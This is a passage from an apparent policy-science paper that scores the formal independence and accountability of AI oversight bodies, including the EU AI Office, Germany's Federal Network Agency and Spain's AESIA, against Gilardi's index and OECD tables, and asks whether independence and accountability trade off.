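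One person assigned all the grades, and Rost warns that another analyst could disagree, especially on the line between "adequate" and "strained". He proposes that several independent raters repeat the exercise. Their agreement would be more informative if they graded the institute and the companies separately. They would also have to account for the institute's move to the prime minister's office three months after the paper appeared.

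## Scoring the EU AI Office and national AI authorities

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The Office's officials can now enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. The Office can fine a company that breaks the rules and add a penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation.

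They cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission is also solely responsible for overseeing the general-purpose models.

### An office that is part of the Commission

The Office's powers come from the AI Act, but its structure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Office is part of the Commission department for digital policy, which supplies its officials and whose annual management plan it follows. Its operating money comes from an EU spending programme for digital technology. The decision does not mention a director, so it provides no term of office or protection from dismissal for one.

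Arndt Wonka and Berthold Rittberger had already adapted Gilardi's index to the EU in *Credibility, Complexity and Uncertainty* (2010), which covers 29 EU agencies. A national regulator has one government above it, but an EU agency deals with the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament, so index items about "the government" have to distinguish between these three. At the European Medicines Agency, for example, the Commission proposes candidates for executive director and a management board chooses one. Every member state has a seat on that board, so the Commission and the member states share control over the post.

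This adaptation still fits the AI Office poorly, because it assumes an agency with its own founding law, board and budget. EU agencies are also legal persons, so they can sign contracts and appear in court in their own name, but the AI Office is not a legal person. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. So when the amended Act makes the Office "exclusively competent" for certain systems, the power legally belongs to the Commission.

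A coder therefore has to decide whose independence to score. The coder can treat the Office as the agency and the Commission as its government, or treat the Commission as the agency, with its president as the head and the member states as the government. The table gives scores for both, on Gilardi's scale from 0 (least independent) to 1. All the scores in this section are the author's own.

| Item | The Office within the Commission | Score | The Commission itself | Score |
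|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | | | | |
| Term of office | no fixed term | 0–0.20 | five years | 0.60 |
| Who appoints | the Commission | 0–0.25 | national leaders and the European Parliament | 0.75 |
| Dismissal | no rule in the founding decision | 0–0.33 | by the EU Court for misconduct, or by Parliament for any reason with a two-thirds vote | 0–0.67 |
| Other government office | only with permission, under EU staff rules | 0.50 | forbidden | 1 |
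| Renewal | no fixed term to renew | 0–1 | no limit | 0 |
| Independence a requirement for the post | not from the Commission | 0 | yes, in the EU treaties | 1 |
| **Relations** | | | | |
| Law states independence | no | 0 | yes, in the EU treaties | 1 |
| Obligations to the government | part of a Commission department | 0 | annual report | 0.67 |
| Obligations to parliament | no known duty of its own | 0–1 | full accountability | 0 |
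| Who can overturn its decisions | the Commission | 0 | only the courts | 1 |
| **Finance and organisation** | | | | |
| Source of the budget | EU money, plus some costs recovered from companies | 0–0.50 | the same | 0–0.50 |
| Control of the budget | the Commission, perhaps with the Office | 0–0.33 | member states and Parliament set it, and EU auditors check it | 0.33–0.67 |
| Internal organisation | the Commission, perhaps with the Office | 0–0.50 | the Commission | 1 |
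| Staff policy | the Commission, perhaps with the Office | 0–0.50 | the Commission, within EU staff rules | 0.50–1 |
| **Competence** | | | | |
| Who regulates the sector | the Office with the Commission, or alone | 0.25–1 | the Commission, alone or with national authorities | 0.75–1 |

The calculation leaves out the board items, as it did for the UK and US institutes, and averages the other four groups:

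- Office, lowest: (0.083 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.08
- Office, highest: (0.380 + 0.25 + 0.458 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.52
- Commission, lowest: (0.558 + 0.668 + 0.458 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.61
- Commission, highest: (0.670 + 0.668 + 0.793 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.78

The Office could score like a ministry unit or like one of Europe's most independent regulators, although the law is the same in both columns. Its scores vary widely mainly because of competence. Without the items that failed Hanretty and Koop's test, the Office scores between 0.03 and 0.29, almost the same as the UK institute. Its power to fine companies has not made it more independent of political control.

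The second column measures a different kind of independence. The treaties protect the Commission well from national governments, which matters if a member state wants to shield a national AI company. But a high score for the Commission doesn't mean that an AI Office evaluator is protected from a commissioner. The Commission is itself a political body that also negotiates trade deals and runs industrial policy, so it could have its own reasons to go easy on an American developer or a promising European one.

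The 2026 amendments did little to change this. They require the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but only within the normal budget procedure. They also let the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which raises its score by at most 0.03. The amendments on the Office's powers and resources do not cover the appointment or dismissal of its director.

The Office also has a mixed mission, because its founding decision gives it the tasks of enforcing the AI Act and supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. This supporting role is milder than the US centre's task of resisting foreign regulation, but the same people still have to promote an industry and police it.

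### The case for a separate agency

In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with legal personality. According to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post summarising reporting by the news site Euractiv, negotiators scaled this down to an office inside the Commission with its own budget line. How much autonomy it would have was still a sensitive subject within the Commission.

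Parliament argued that an independent office with enough money and staff would prevent countries from applying the Act differently and would better protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A separate agency could have a director with a fixed term and a board that no single commissioner controls. But Parliament's version would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities. It would have scored higher than the present AI Office on the items about the agency's head and lower on competence.

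Supporters of keeping the Office inside the Commission stress speed and consistency. The Commission set up the Office before the AI Act became law so that preparations could start at once. In its 2026 amendments, the EU justified the Office's wider role on grounds of "coherence, clarity and effectiveness". The Commission already enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, many of which now contain AI systems. A separate agency might investigate the same chatbot at the same time as the Commission and reach a different conclusion.

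Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for using that power. An AI agency could probably get binding powers on similar terms, but precise conditions would be hard to write while the thresholds for severe risk remain unsettled.

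EU law already has two compromises that would avoid much of this problem. In the first, the European Medicines Agency assesses medicines and the Commission then decides whether to authorise them. A similar AI agency could test models and publish its findings, while the Commission decided on fines and bans. A commissioner could still decline to act, but could not easily hide the test result. The second is the EU's anti-fraud office. It is part of the Commission, but its director-general serves a single seven-year term, takes no instructions on investigations and can sue the Commission to defend the office's independence.

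The first compromise looks better for AI because it separates the technical finding from the political decision, though the second would be quicker to introduce. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the Office needs an upgrade, so the Commission will be judging whether to reduce its own control.

### What Article 70 leaves to national governments

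*Article 70* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. Governments must give the authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff, with expertise in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments changed only the article's paragraph on guidance to companies.

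Article 70 does not specify who appoints the head of an authority, how long the head serves or who can dismiss the head. It also contains no explicit ban on instructions from ministers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much more detailed:

| | AI Act, Article 70 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | independent, impartial and unbiased use of powers | "complete independence" |
| Instructions | no explicit rule | members may neither seek nor take them |
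| Appointment | no rule | a transparent procedure run by parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body |
| Term | no rule | at least four years |
| Dismissal | no rule | only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions of the post |
| Staff | enough permanent staff with the right expertise | enough staff, whom the authority chooses and directs |
| Budget | adequate | adequate, with a separate and public annual budget |
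| Reporting | the government reports on the authority's resources | the authority reports on its work every year |

Gilardi's index can show how much each law guarantees before a national parliament adds anything. Competence depends on each country's division of tasks, so this calculation uses only the other three groups:

- Article 70: (0 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.08
- GDPR: (0.553 + 0.835 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.55

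Article 70 earns points only for stating that authorities must be independent, so a member state could comply with its wording and still create a body that scores close to zero. Hungary made a minister its market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the rules on AI systems. A minister can hardly be independent of the government, although the Hungarian government could argue that Article 70 only requires independence from the companies an authority supervises.

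### How the Court reads "complete independence"

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the data protection standard strictly. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it examined German state governments' power to scrutinise the authorities that supervised how private companies used personal data. The Court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the standard, because an authority might comply in advance with what it expected the government to want.

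Anticipated obedience occurs when an authority does what it expects a minister to want without being told. The Court avoided having to detect it by ruling out the power to interfere. The difficulty of detecting it is also the best argument for scoring laws, since a law can show that a minister has the means to interfere even if nobody can prove the minister used them.

Two later cases dealt with less obvious means of influence. In one, *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court ruled that Austria's data protection authority was not completely independent, even though it took no instructions. The official who managed it had a superior in the federal administration, its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. The AI Office would fail the same test, because its officials belong to a Commission department.

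*Commission v Hungary* (2014) arose after Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The Court accepted that countries can reorganise their authorities, but held that they must respect the term of the person in office. Gilardi's item on dismissal does not cover this tactic, because a government that abolishes a post does not formally dismiss anyone.

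The Court might one day read Article 70 similarly to how it read EU energy law in a 2021 ruling. *Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the Court required an independent public body to be able to act completely freely, protected from any instruction or outside influence. But EU energy law explicitly bans instructions from governments, while Article 70 does not specify from whom an authority must be independent. Until the Court rules on the question, a coder has to allow for both readings.

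### Germany's Federal Network Agency

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, became the country's main authority for the AI Act on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The lower house of parliament voted on the implementing law on 11 June, and the upper house consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026).

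The agency's president has better protection than the AI Act requires, because EU electricity law covers the heads of energy regulators. Their terms must last five to seven years and be renewable only once, and governments can dismiss them only for misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. If Germany moved AI oversight to a new agency, the AI Act would not require any of these rules.

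According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Advisory Council*, a council of 16 members of the lower house and 16 state politicians from the upper house proposes the agency's president and two vice presidents. The federal government makes the final decision. The council gives parties and states influence over the appointments, but it may also expose the agency to political pressure. In a case that reached the Bundesgerichtshof (2025), Germany's highest civil court, a complainant alleged that the council's political influence had led the agency to set an excessive rate of return for network operators.

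Germany's new *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) creates two levels of independence within one agency. A special chamber supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. The law describes this chamber as completely independent and forbids it to take instructions, in wording very close to the GDPR's. Article 74 of the AI Act requires this because authorities for such systems must meet data protection standards. The German law has no similar ban on instructions for the agency's other AI work.

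The chamber's three members are the agency's president and vice presidents, so they could be immune from instructions when they examine a police force's face recognition system but perhaps not when they examine a company's recruitment software. Even in energy regulation, the research service reports, lawyers disagree about the ministry's power to instruct the agency, with some holding that EU law rules it out and others that democracy requires it.

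The law also requires the agency to get the finance ministry's agreement before it enforces the AI Act against one of the ministry's own federal tax authorities over a suspected breach by an AI system. If they do not agree by the deadline, the ministry takes over the case. No German authority can fine a public body under the Act. Governments are among the biggest users of high-risk AI, so an AI authority needs independence from ministries both as its political masters and as organisations it regulates. Gilardi's index has no separate item for the second kind.

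### The Spanish agency and a data protection commissioner

Spain created its Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, before the AI Act became law. It is a separate legal person attached to the digital ministry. Under its statute, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs both the agency and its governing council. The council appoints the director on the chair's proposal.

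AESIA's board chooses the agency's head, so a coder who read the criterion literally would give this appointment the highest score. But a government official leads the board and proposes the candidate, so a coder who looked at who controls the choice would give it 0.

For comparison, the last column shows the scores for Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, who has to meet the GDPR standard. The government proposes a candidate, and parliament elects the commissioner for a five-year term, renewable once.

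| Item | AESIA | Score | Federal Network Agency | Score | Data protection commissioner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | | | | | | |
| Term of office | none fixed | 0–0.20 | five years | 0.60 | five years | 0.60 |
| Who appoints | its council, under a secretary of state | 0–1 | government, after the council's proposal | 0.25–0.75 | government proposes, parliament elects | 0.75 |
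| Dismissal | by its council, with no set grounds | 0–0.33 | only for misconduct or unfitness | 0.67 | only for misconduct or unfitness | 0.67 |
| Other government office | restricted by general rules | 0.50–1 | forbidden | 1 | forbidden | 1 |
| Renewal | no fixed term to renew | 0–1 | once | 0.50 | once | 0.50 |
| Independence a requirement for the post | only for the agency as a whole | 0–1 | only for the agency as a whole | 0–1 | yes | 1 |
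| **Relations** | | | | | | |
| Law states independence | Article 70 | 1 | Article 70 | 1 | GDPR | 1 |
| Obligations to the government | attached to a ministry | 0–0.33 | under a ministry, to a disputed extent | 0–0.67 | annual report | 0.67 |
| Obligations to parliament | no known duty of its own | 0–1 | annual report only from the chamber | 0–1 | annual report | 0.67 |
| Who can overturn its decisions | courts, perhaps the ministry | 0–1 | finance ministry in tax cases, perhaps others | 0–0.33 | only courts | 1 |
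| **Finance and organisation** | | | | | | |
| Source of the budget | state | 0 | state, with fees in other sectors | 0–0.50 | state | 0 |
| Control of the budget | agency and government | 0.33 | ministry, parliament and auditors | 0–0.67 | auditors | 0.67 |
| Internal organisation | agency and government | 0.50 | agency and government | 0.50 | commissioner | 1 |
| Staff policy | agency and government | 0.50 | agency and government | 0.50 | commissioner | 1 |
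| **Competence** | | | | | | |
| Who regulates the sector | shared with other authorities | 0.25–0.75 | shared with other authorities | 0.25–0.75 | shared with state commissioners | 0.75 |

The totals, again without the board items, are:

- AESIA: from (0.083 + 0.25 + 0.333 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.23 to (0.755 + 0.833 + 0.333 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.67
- Federal Network Agency: from (0.503 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.31 to (0.753 + 0.75 + 0.543 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.70
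- Data protection commissioner: (0.753 + 0.835 + 0.668 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.75

The commissioner scores higher than either AI authority, even on the reading most generous to the authorities. Excluding the items that failed Hanretty and Koop's test widens the gap, with the commissioner at 0.77, the Federal Network Agency at 0.38–0.65 and AESIA at 0.26–0.61. The German and Spanish ranges overlap too much to rank the two authorities meaningfully.

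Germany's special chamber would score between 0.65 and 0.87 on the full index. It has the same leaders as the rest of the agency, so nearly all the improvement comes from the ban on instructions, its sole authority over its decisions and its control over its staff. A government can therefore raise an authority's formal independence considerably without creating a new institution.

The commissioner does less well on the OECD's 2013 table. The author calculates a score between 2.9 and 3.3 on its scale from 0 (best) to 6. The commissioner gets the worst possible score on funding because all the money comes from the state, although the GDPR requires a separate public budget and enough resources. An authority can therefore meet the EU's strictest legal standard and still score near the middle of the OECD's scale.

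### Authorities named and authorities staffed

Many EU member states had no national AI authority to score by 2 August 2025, the deadline for naming one. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that a week before the deadline, most member states were behind schedule and many had not yet put their choices into law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026.

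Even the count of eight was too high, because the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of them as awaiting a final national decision, including Spain's AESIA, which had existed since 2023. Ireland's contact point was a minister.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, had a more complete count as of 17 June 2026. Nine countries had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, one to enforce the rules on AI systems and one to approve the organisations that certify them. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had named neither. Germany was among the twelve, so its July law brought the number of countries with an enforcement authority in law to at least ten. Poland's lower house had also passed a bill to create an AI commission, but the bill still had to go through the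 upper house.

An authority can be named in law without having staff to do the work. There is no comparable public count of the staff these authorities assign to AI, so nobody can say how many of the ten are ready to enforce the Act. Many countries chose existing agencies because they already have employees and offices. Ireland gave the job to 15 existing bodies. But an energy or telecoms regulator may have few people who can examine an AI model.

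Article 70 should eventually provide better information, because it requires each government to report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' funding and staffing and assess whether both are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where national representatives meet, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. In Germany the digital ministry makes this report, so the agency cannot use it to tell the Commission directly that it is understaffed.

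Neither Gilardi's index nor the OECD's 2013 table would reveal such a shortage. The German data protection commissioner would still score 0.75 with three employees.

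## Whether independence and accountability trade off

Many people assume that a regulator can gain independence only by losing accountability. Voters elect a parliament, parliament supports a government, and the government directs its ministries. An agency outside this chain makes decisions that no elected politician has to defend, so each extra protection for its head takes some influence away from the voters' representatives. When Gilardi introduced his index, he described independent agencies as institutions that "are not democratically accountable". In *Accountability of central banks*, De Haan, Amtenbrink and Eijffinger (1999) cite a stronger version of this view, that democracy requires limits on a central bank's independence to keep it close to what elected representatives want.

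The OECD takes the opposite view. Koske and colleagues call accountability "the other side of the coin of independence". A regulator gets its powers from the legislature, so it owes an explanation of how it uses them, and the more freedom it has, the more it should explain. De Haan and colleagues add that a central bank whose policy lacks broad political support will sooner or later lose its independence, so a bank that justifies itself well should keep more of it in the long run.

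If accountability means control, it trades off with independence by definition, but under Bovens's definition, whether the two trade off is an empirical question. The indices are a natural source of evidence, but each has an answer built into its scoring.

### The answers built into the scores

Two of Gilardi's 21 items ask what the agency owes the government and parliament. An agency with no obligations scores 1 on each, and one that is "fully accountable", a term the coding rules do not define, scores 0. The invented AI commission sends annual reports for information, which scores 0.67 on both. Changing only these two answers gives:

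- No obligations to either: relations group (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1, index 0.63
- Annual reports for information: relations group 0.835, index 0.60
- Full accountability to both: relations group (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, index 0.53

The commission would therefore score as most independent if it reported to nobody. Gilardi could reply that he set out to measure only independence, and that a government which has to approve an agency's report has real leverage over it. This reply supports a low score for reports that need approval, but it gives little reason to mark an agency down for sending parliament a report that parliament can only read.

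Distance from ministers improves a regulator's accountability score in the OECD's 2013 table, as well as its independence score. Answering directly to parliament instead of the government improves the accountability score by 0.67 points out of six. The score improves by another 0.67 if the regulator doesn't need the government's approval for new rules, and by 0.50 if a court hears final appeals instead of a ministry.

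Suppose a parliament takes an AI regulator away from a ministry. Parliament now appoints and dismisses the regulator's leaders, the regulator answers to parliament, and it can make rules without the ministry's approval. On the 2013 tables, its independence score improves by 0.43 points and its accountability score by 1.33, although it has no new duty to publish or explain anything. A few reforms like this would make the two scores improve together.

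The OECD kept at least one of these questions in 2018. It asked regulators whether they were directly accountable to parliament or to "government or representatives from the regulated industry", and it counted accountability to parliament as closer to good practice. The OECD may have dropped the question about approval of new rules in the revision that *The 2018 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* describes, since the OECD's main chapter on the results does not mention it.

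The remaining question does measure a real difference between regulators. Most of those that answered directly to parliament also presented their activity report to a parliamentary committee in person, where members could question them. Fewer than a third of the others presented a report to the legislature.

### What a correlation of 0.60 can show

The OECD's main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.60 between the independence and accountability scores in its 2018 data. A rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the regulators in the same order and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The data contain 200 observations from 163 regulators, because a regulator that covers several sectors appears once for each. Chance alone would almost never produce a correlation this strong in a sample this size, and the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.5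 to 0.7. The OECD found a positive correlation again in its 2023 data.

This is good evidence that independent economic regulators are not, as a group, the least accountable ones on the OECD's measure. It is weak evidence of what happens when a government makes a particular regulator more independent. A common cause, such as a government's resources, could raise both independence and accountability across regulators, even if making any one regulator more independent would reduce its accountability.

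The same thing could be happening with regulators. Suppose that every regulator's scores, with higher meaning better, come from two choices:

- independence = c + t
- accountability = c − t

Here c is how much care legislators took over the regulator's design, and t is how far they favoured independence over accountability. Within any one regulator, each point of independence gained by raising t costs exactly one point of accountability, which is the strictest trade-off possible. If c and t are unrelated, the correlation across regulators is:

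(variance of c − variance of t) ÷ (variance of c + variance of t)

If c has twice the standard deviation of t, its variance is four times as large, and the correlation is (4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.6. The OECD's result could therefore occur even if every regulator faced a strict trade-off.

Some regulators are designed more carefully than others, which may help explain why independence and accountability scores are correlated. Energy and e-communications regulators score best on both scales, and air transport regulators score badly on both. EU law has also pushed member states to reform several parts of a regulator's design at once. Sector differences cannot fully explain the correlation, because the OECD found that it was particularly strong among energy and e-communications regulators. But even within a sector, some countries write much more thorough statutes than others.

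Some regulators do not fit the pattern. Koske and colleagues placed Ofgem, the British energy regulator, around the OECD average for independence but high on accountability. Ofgem publishes a yearly work programme with performance indicators, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts. Most of the energy regulators that the OECD surveyed in French-speaking African countries were legally independent, but none presented an activity report to the legislature.

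The result also depends on how researchers group the questions. The Paris Dauphine team's analysis treated independence from government and scrutiny of the regulator as separate dimensions, which the OECD describes as independent of each other. Some statistical methods force dimensions to be unrelated, so this does not refute the 0.60 correlation, but it suggests that the "single coin" finding partly reflects how the OECD combined its scores.

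To find a trade-off within regulators, researchers would have to follow the same ones through reforms. Both of the OECD's average scores rose between 2018 and 2023, but some regulators could have gained on one scale and lost on the other. Independence and accountability both seem to have risen under Mexico's 2013 energy reform. Besides the longer terms and new funding, the reform required the regulator to publish more data, consult two new advisory bodies and send its draft rules to a federal commission that checks whether their benefits outweigh their costs. One reform proves little, but it shows that a legislature can add both kinds of provision at once.

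Measuring independence and accountability separately would allow a cleaner comparison. The dataset that Jordana, Fernández-i-Marín and Bianculli introduced in *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state* scores political independence and public accountability using different items, so no provision counts toward both. Differences between careful and careless legislators still affect any comparison between agencies, however good the measures are.

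### Parliament's reports and ministers' orders

Gilardi's scoring also conflicts with the finding in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that agencies with heavier reporting duties to the legislature tended to be more independent on the other items. But the item on duties to the government was not among the four that Hanretty and Koop dropped, so it behaved roughly as Gilardi had assumed, with agencies that had heavier duties to ministers tending to be less independent.

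This is also consistent with a trade-off. A parliament that gives up control over an agency may demand reports in return. The reports would then be compensation for a real loss of control. But this explanation depends on reports and control being different things, so that a legislature can have more of one and less of the other.

Central banks provide the clearest evidence of a trade-off and the clearest example of how a definition can create one. De Haan and colleagues scored the laws of 16 central banks, as they stood in 1997, on 13 yes-or-no questions about accountability. They then compared the scores with an index of independence. The correlations in the table are calculated from their published regressions.

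| Aspect of accountability | What the law must provide | Correlation with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives (4 questions) | goals for the bank that are ranked, clear and expressed in numbers | 0.31 |
| Transparency (3 questions) | a policy report, prompt minutes of meetings, and an explanation of how far the bank met its goals | −0.46 |
| Final responsibility (6 questions) | parliamentary monitoring, a government or parliamentary right to instruct the bank, a review and an appeal when someone uses that right, a law that a simple majority can change, and dismissal for poor performance | −0.75 |
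| All 13 questions | | −0.41 |

With just 16 banks, only the result for final responsibility is statistically significant. That result is strong, but the two indices partly measure the same provision in opposite directions. One of the three parts of the independence index also covers who bears final responsibility for monetary policy. If the government can instruct a bank, the bank scores lower on independence and up to three points higher on accountability, because the questions about review and appeal only apply where there is a right to instruct.

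The choice of index also matters. De Haan and colleagues report that an earlier study found a significant negative link between independence and accountability, using the same measure of independence but a different measure of accountability. The link disappeared when they replaced the independence measure with either of two others, one of them Cukierman's.

The negative figure for transparency is more interesting, because nothing measured by its three questions takes power away from the bank. The figure may be due to chance, or it may reflect the habits of the time, when Germany's very independent Bundesbank released its minutes only after thirty years. The new European Central Bank scored low on legal accountability, but it chose to hold press conferences and explain its decisions straight after its meetings. Its president also offered to appear before the European Parliament at least four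 times a year, and none of these practices made the bank easier for governments to influence.

*A Theory of Central Bank Accountability* distinguishes between reducing uncertainty about a central bank's goals and making it easier for the government to override the bank's decisions. Both make the bank more accountable, but only easier overrides reduce its independence.

### Which parts of accountability cost independence

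Reporting, control, sanction and contestation often go under the single name of accountability, but the indices treat them very differently.

| | What happens | Gilardi's index | OECD tables of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | the body explains what it has done | lowers independence | five of the nine accountability questions reward it |
| Control | someone directs the body, or blocks or reverses its decisions | lowers independence | instructions and reversals worsen independence; government approval of new rules worsens accountability |
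| Sanction | someone punishes the body or its head for past conduct | easier dismissal lowers independence | dismissal by the government worsens independence; no accountability question covers sanctions |
| Contestation | people affected get a decision reviewed | a specialist review body lowers independence; courts make no difference | a specialist review body worsens independence; a final appeal to a court improves accountability |

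Of these, only control necessarily reduces independence, because if a minister can order an AI institute to drop a test, the institute does not have the final say over that test.

An oversight body loses little independence by reporting on its work if it does so in public and after it has acted. Latvia's utilities regulator reports to parliament every year and often attends its committees, and its commissioners can lose office only if they resign, fall ill or are convicted. A report that goes to a minister first is riskier, because staff who know the minister will read their draft may tone it down.

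Accountability is harder to reconcile with independence when it includes sanctions. Bovens requires that some consequence be possible, and de Haan and colleagues call sanctions a crucial element of accountability, yet the OECD's accountability table omits them. Whether a sanction threatens independence depends on what triggers it. In New Zealand, the governor of the central bank agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for missing it, but the bank was free to choose how to meet the target. If the minister could have fired the governor over any unwelcome interest rate, the governor would have had to clear each decision in advance, and the minister would in effect have controlled interest rates.

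AI oversight has no equivalent of an inflation target. The nearest thing might be an institute's rate of finding faults that researchers have planted in models. Parliament could set a required rate and allow dismissal only for missing it badly, so a minister who disliked an accurate report would have no grounds to remove anyone. The rate would have to cover many kinds of fault, or the institute would learn to look only for the kinds it measured.

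A government's control over a public body can itself be more or less accountable. Until the late 1990s, the Dutch finance minister had a legal right to instruct the central bank. De Haan and colleagues argue that this made the minister answerable to parliament for monetary policy even when no instruction came, because not giving one implied approval of the bank's policy. They say that the law should specify when a government can use such an override, that the government should announce its use publicly, and that the bank should be able to appeal.

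A similar rule would suit an AI safety institute. To stop the institute from publishing a test result, a minister would have to issue a public order with reasons, and the institute could object. Some results would have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but the minister could still announce that an order existed. On Gilardi's scale, the score is 0.33 when a government can overturn decisions only under set conditions. The invented commission, whose decisions can now be overturned only by a court, would fall from 0.60 to 0.57. The UK institute, which ministers can direct as they like, would gain about 0.02. For a body inside a ministry, making the power to interfere explicit and public would improve both independence and accountability.

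### The AI bodies on both scales

The table shows the AI bodies' scores on Gilardi's index and the OECD's 2013 accountability table, with Germany's data protection commissioner for comparison. The author calculated all the scores.

| Body | Independence (Gilardi, 1 is best) | Accountability (OECD, 0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | 0–0.20 | 1.8–4.7 |
| UK institute | 0.03–0.26 | 1.0–5.3 |
| EU AI Office | 0.08–0.52 | 0.7–4.7 |
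| Spain's AESIA | 0.23–0.67 | 0.7–4.7 |
| Germany's Federal Network Agency | 0.31–0.70 | 0.7–4.7 |
| German data protection commissioner | 0.75 | 0–2.5 |

The accountability scores for the last four bodies are new. For the AI Office, AESIA and the Federal Network Agency, three of the nine answers are fairly clear. These bodies are accountable to the executive (6), the law defines their duties (0), and a court hears the final appeal (0). The other six answers depend on practice that is still developing or on how a coder reads the rules, so each body's score lies between 6 ÷ 9 = 0.7 and 42 ÷ 9 = 4.7.

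The commissioner gets the best answer on five questions if parliament, which elects the commissioner, counts as the body the office answers to. The GDPR requires a public annual report and a public budget, the law defines the commissioner's duties, and people can appeal to a court. Of the other four questions, three are open and one is only partly open because the duty to report already earns a quarter of the credit. The worst possible score is therefore (6 + 6 + 6 + 4.5) ÷ 9 = 2.5.

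The commissioner probably scores highest on both scales, which fits the OECD's view. But the same EU regulation required both the independence and the reporting, so this is another example of careful legislators and doesn't show whether more of one means less of the other. Among the five AI bodies, the accountability ranges overlap so much that the correlation with independence could be positive or negative.

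The two institutes at the top of the table are evidence that dependence on ministers does not guarantee accountability. In theory, ministers direct the institute and parliament or Congress questions the ministers, but legislators can only do this if they know what the ministers asked for. The UK's technology secretary used a public letter to instruct the institute to change its work, so Parliament could ask about it. When a White House office reportedly asked the US centre's staff to report to it informally, Congress had no order to examine, so the centre lost independence without becoming more accountable.

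### Who could challenge an AI body

Reports and hearings mostly serve politicians, but Pettit asks what ordinary people can do about a decision that harms them. In his comparison, elections make people indirect authors of government policy, and contestation makes them its editors, who can object to a passage and expect an answer. Elections protect majorities fairly well, but someone harmed by a popular decision needs the chance to object, because the next election is unlikely to help.

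Contestation does not give objectors a veto, and Pettit accepts that many of them will lose. In later work he proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose should be able to see the result as bad luck under a process that took their interests seriously, not as the work of someone else's will. To meet this standard, he looks to rules that constrain decisions in advance, consultation before a decision, and appeals afterwards.

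The OECD's accountability table has questions on consultation and appeals, so it comes closer to Pettit's concerns than Gilardi's index does. In 2018 most regulators published draft decisions for comment, and only 6 percent of those did not respond to the comments. But a regulator gets full marks for appeals if a court hears them, regardless of who can bring a case.

For AI bodies, the most important detail is who can take them to court. A company that the EU AI Office fines can take the Commission to court. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, and a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the Office. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to go to court if the authority fails to act. The GDPR gives complainants that right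 if a data protection authority has not updated them on their complaint within three months.

This imbalance could lead an authority that wants to avoid losing in court to lean towards clearance, even if no minister or company puts pressure on it. A developer whose model is wrongly restricted has lawyers and a right of appeal. The people put at risk by a wrongly cleared model may never find out, and most of them could not bring a case if they did.

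The safety institutes are harder still to challenge, because they make no binding decisions. If the UK institute missed a dangerous capability, an outside researcher could publish a rebuttal or write to a member of Parliament, but no known procedure would oblige the institute to rerun the test. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had immediate effects, but the government had published no criteria, so even the company had little to argue against. The restrictions fail the first step of Pettit's standard, because people have to see the reasons for a decision before they can contest them.

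A specialist review panel could fill part of the gap. Researchers, companies and groups representing the public could bring evidence that a test was badly designed, and the panel could order a new one. It would need access to confidential results and a way to reject frivolous complaints quickly. Developers would probably use the panel more than anyone else unless the law provided funding for some of the other side's costs.

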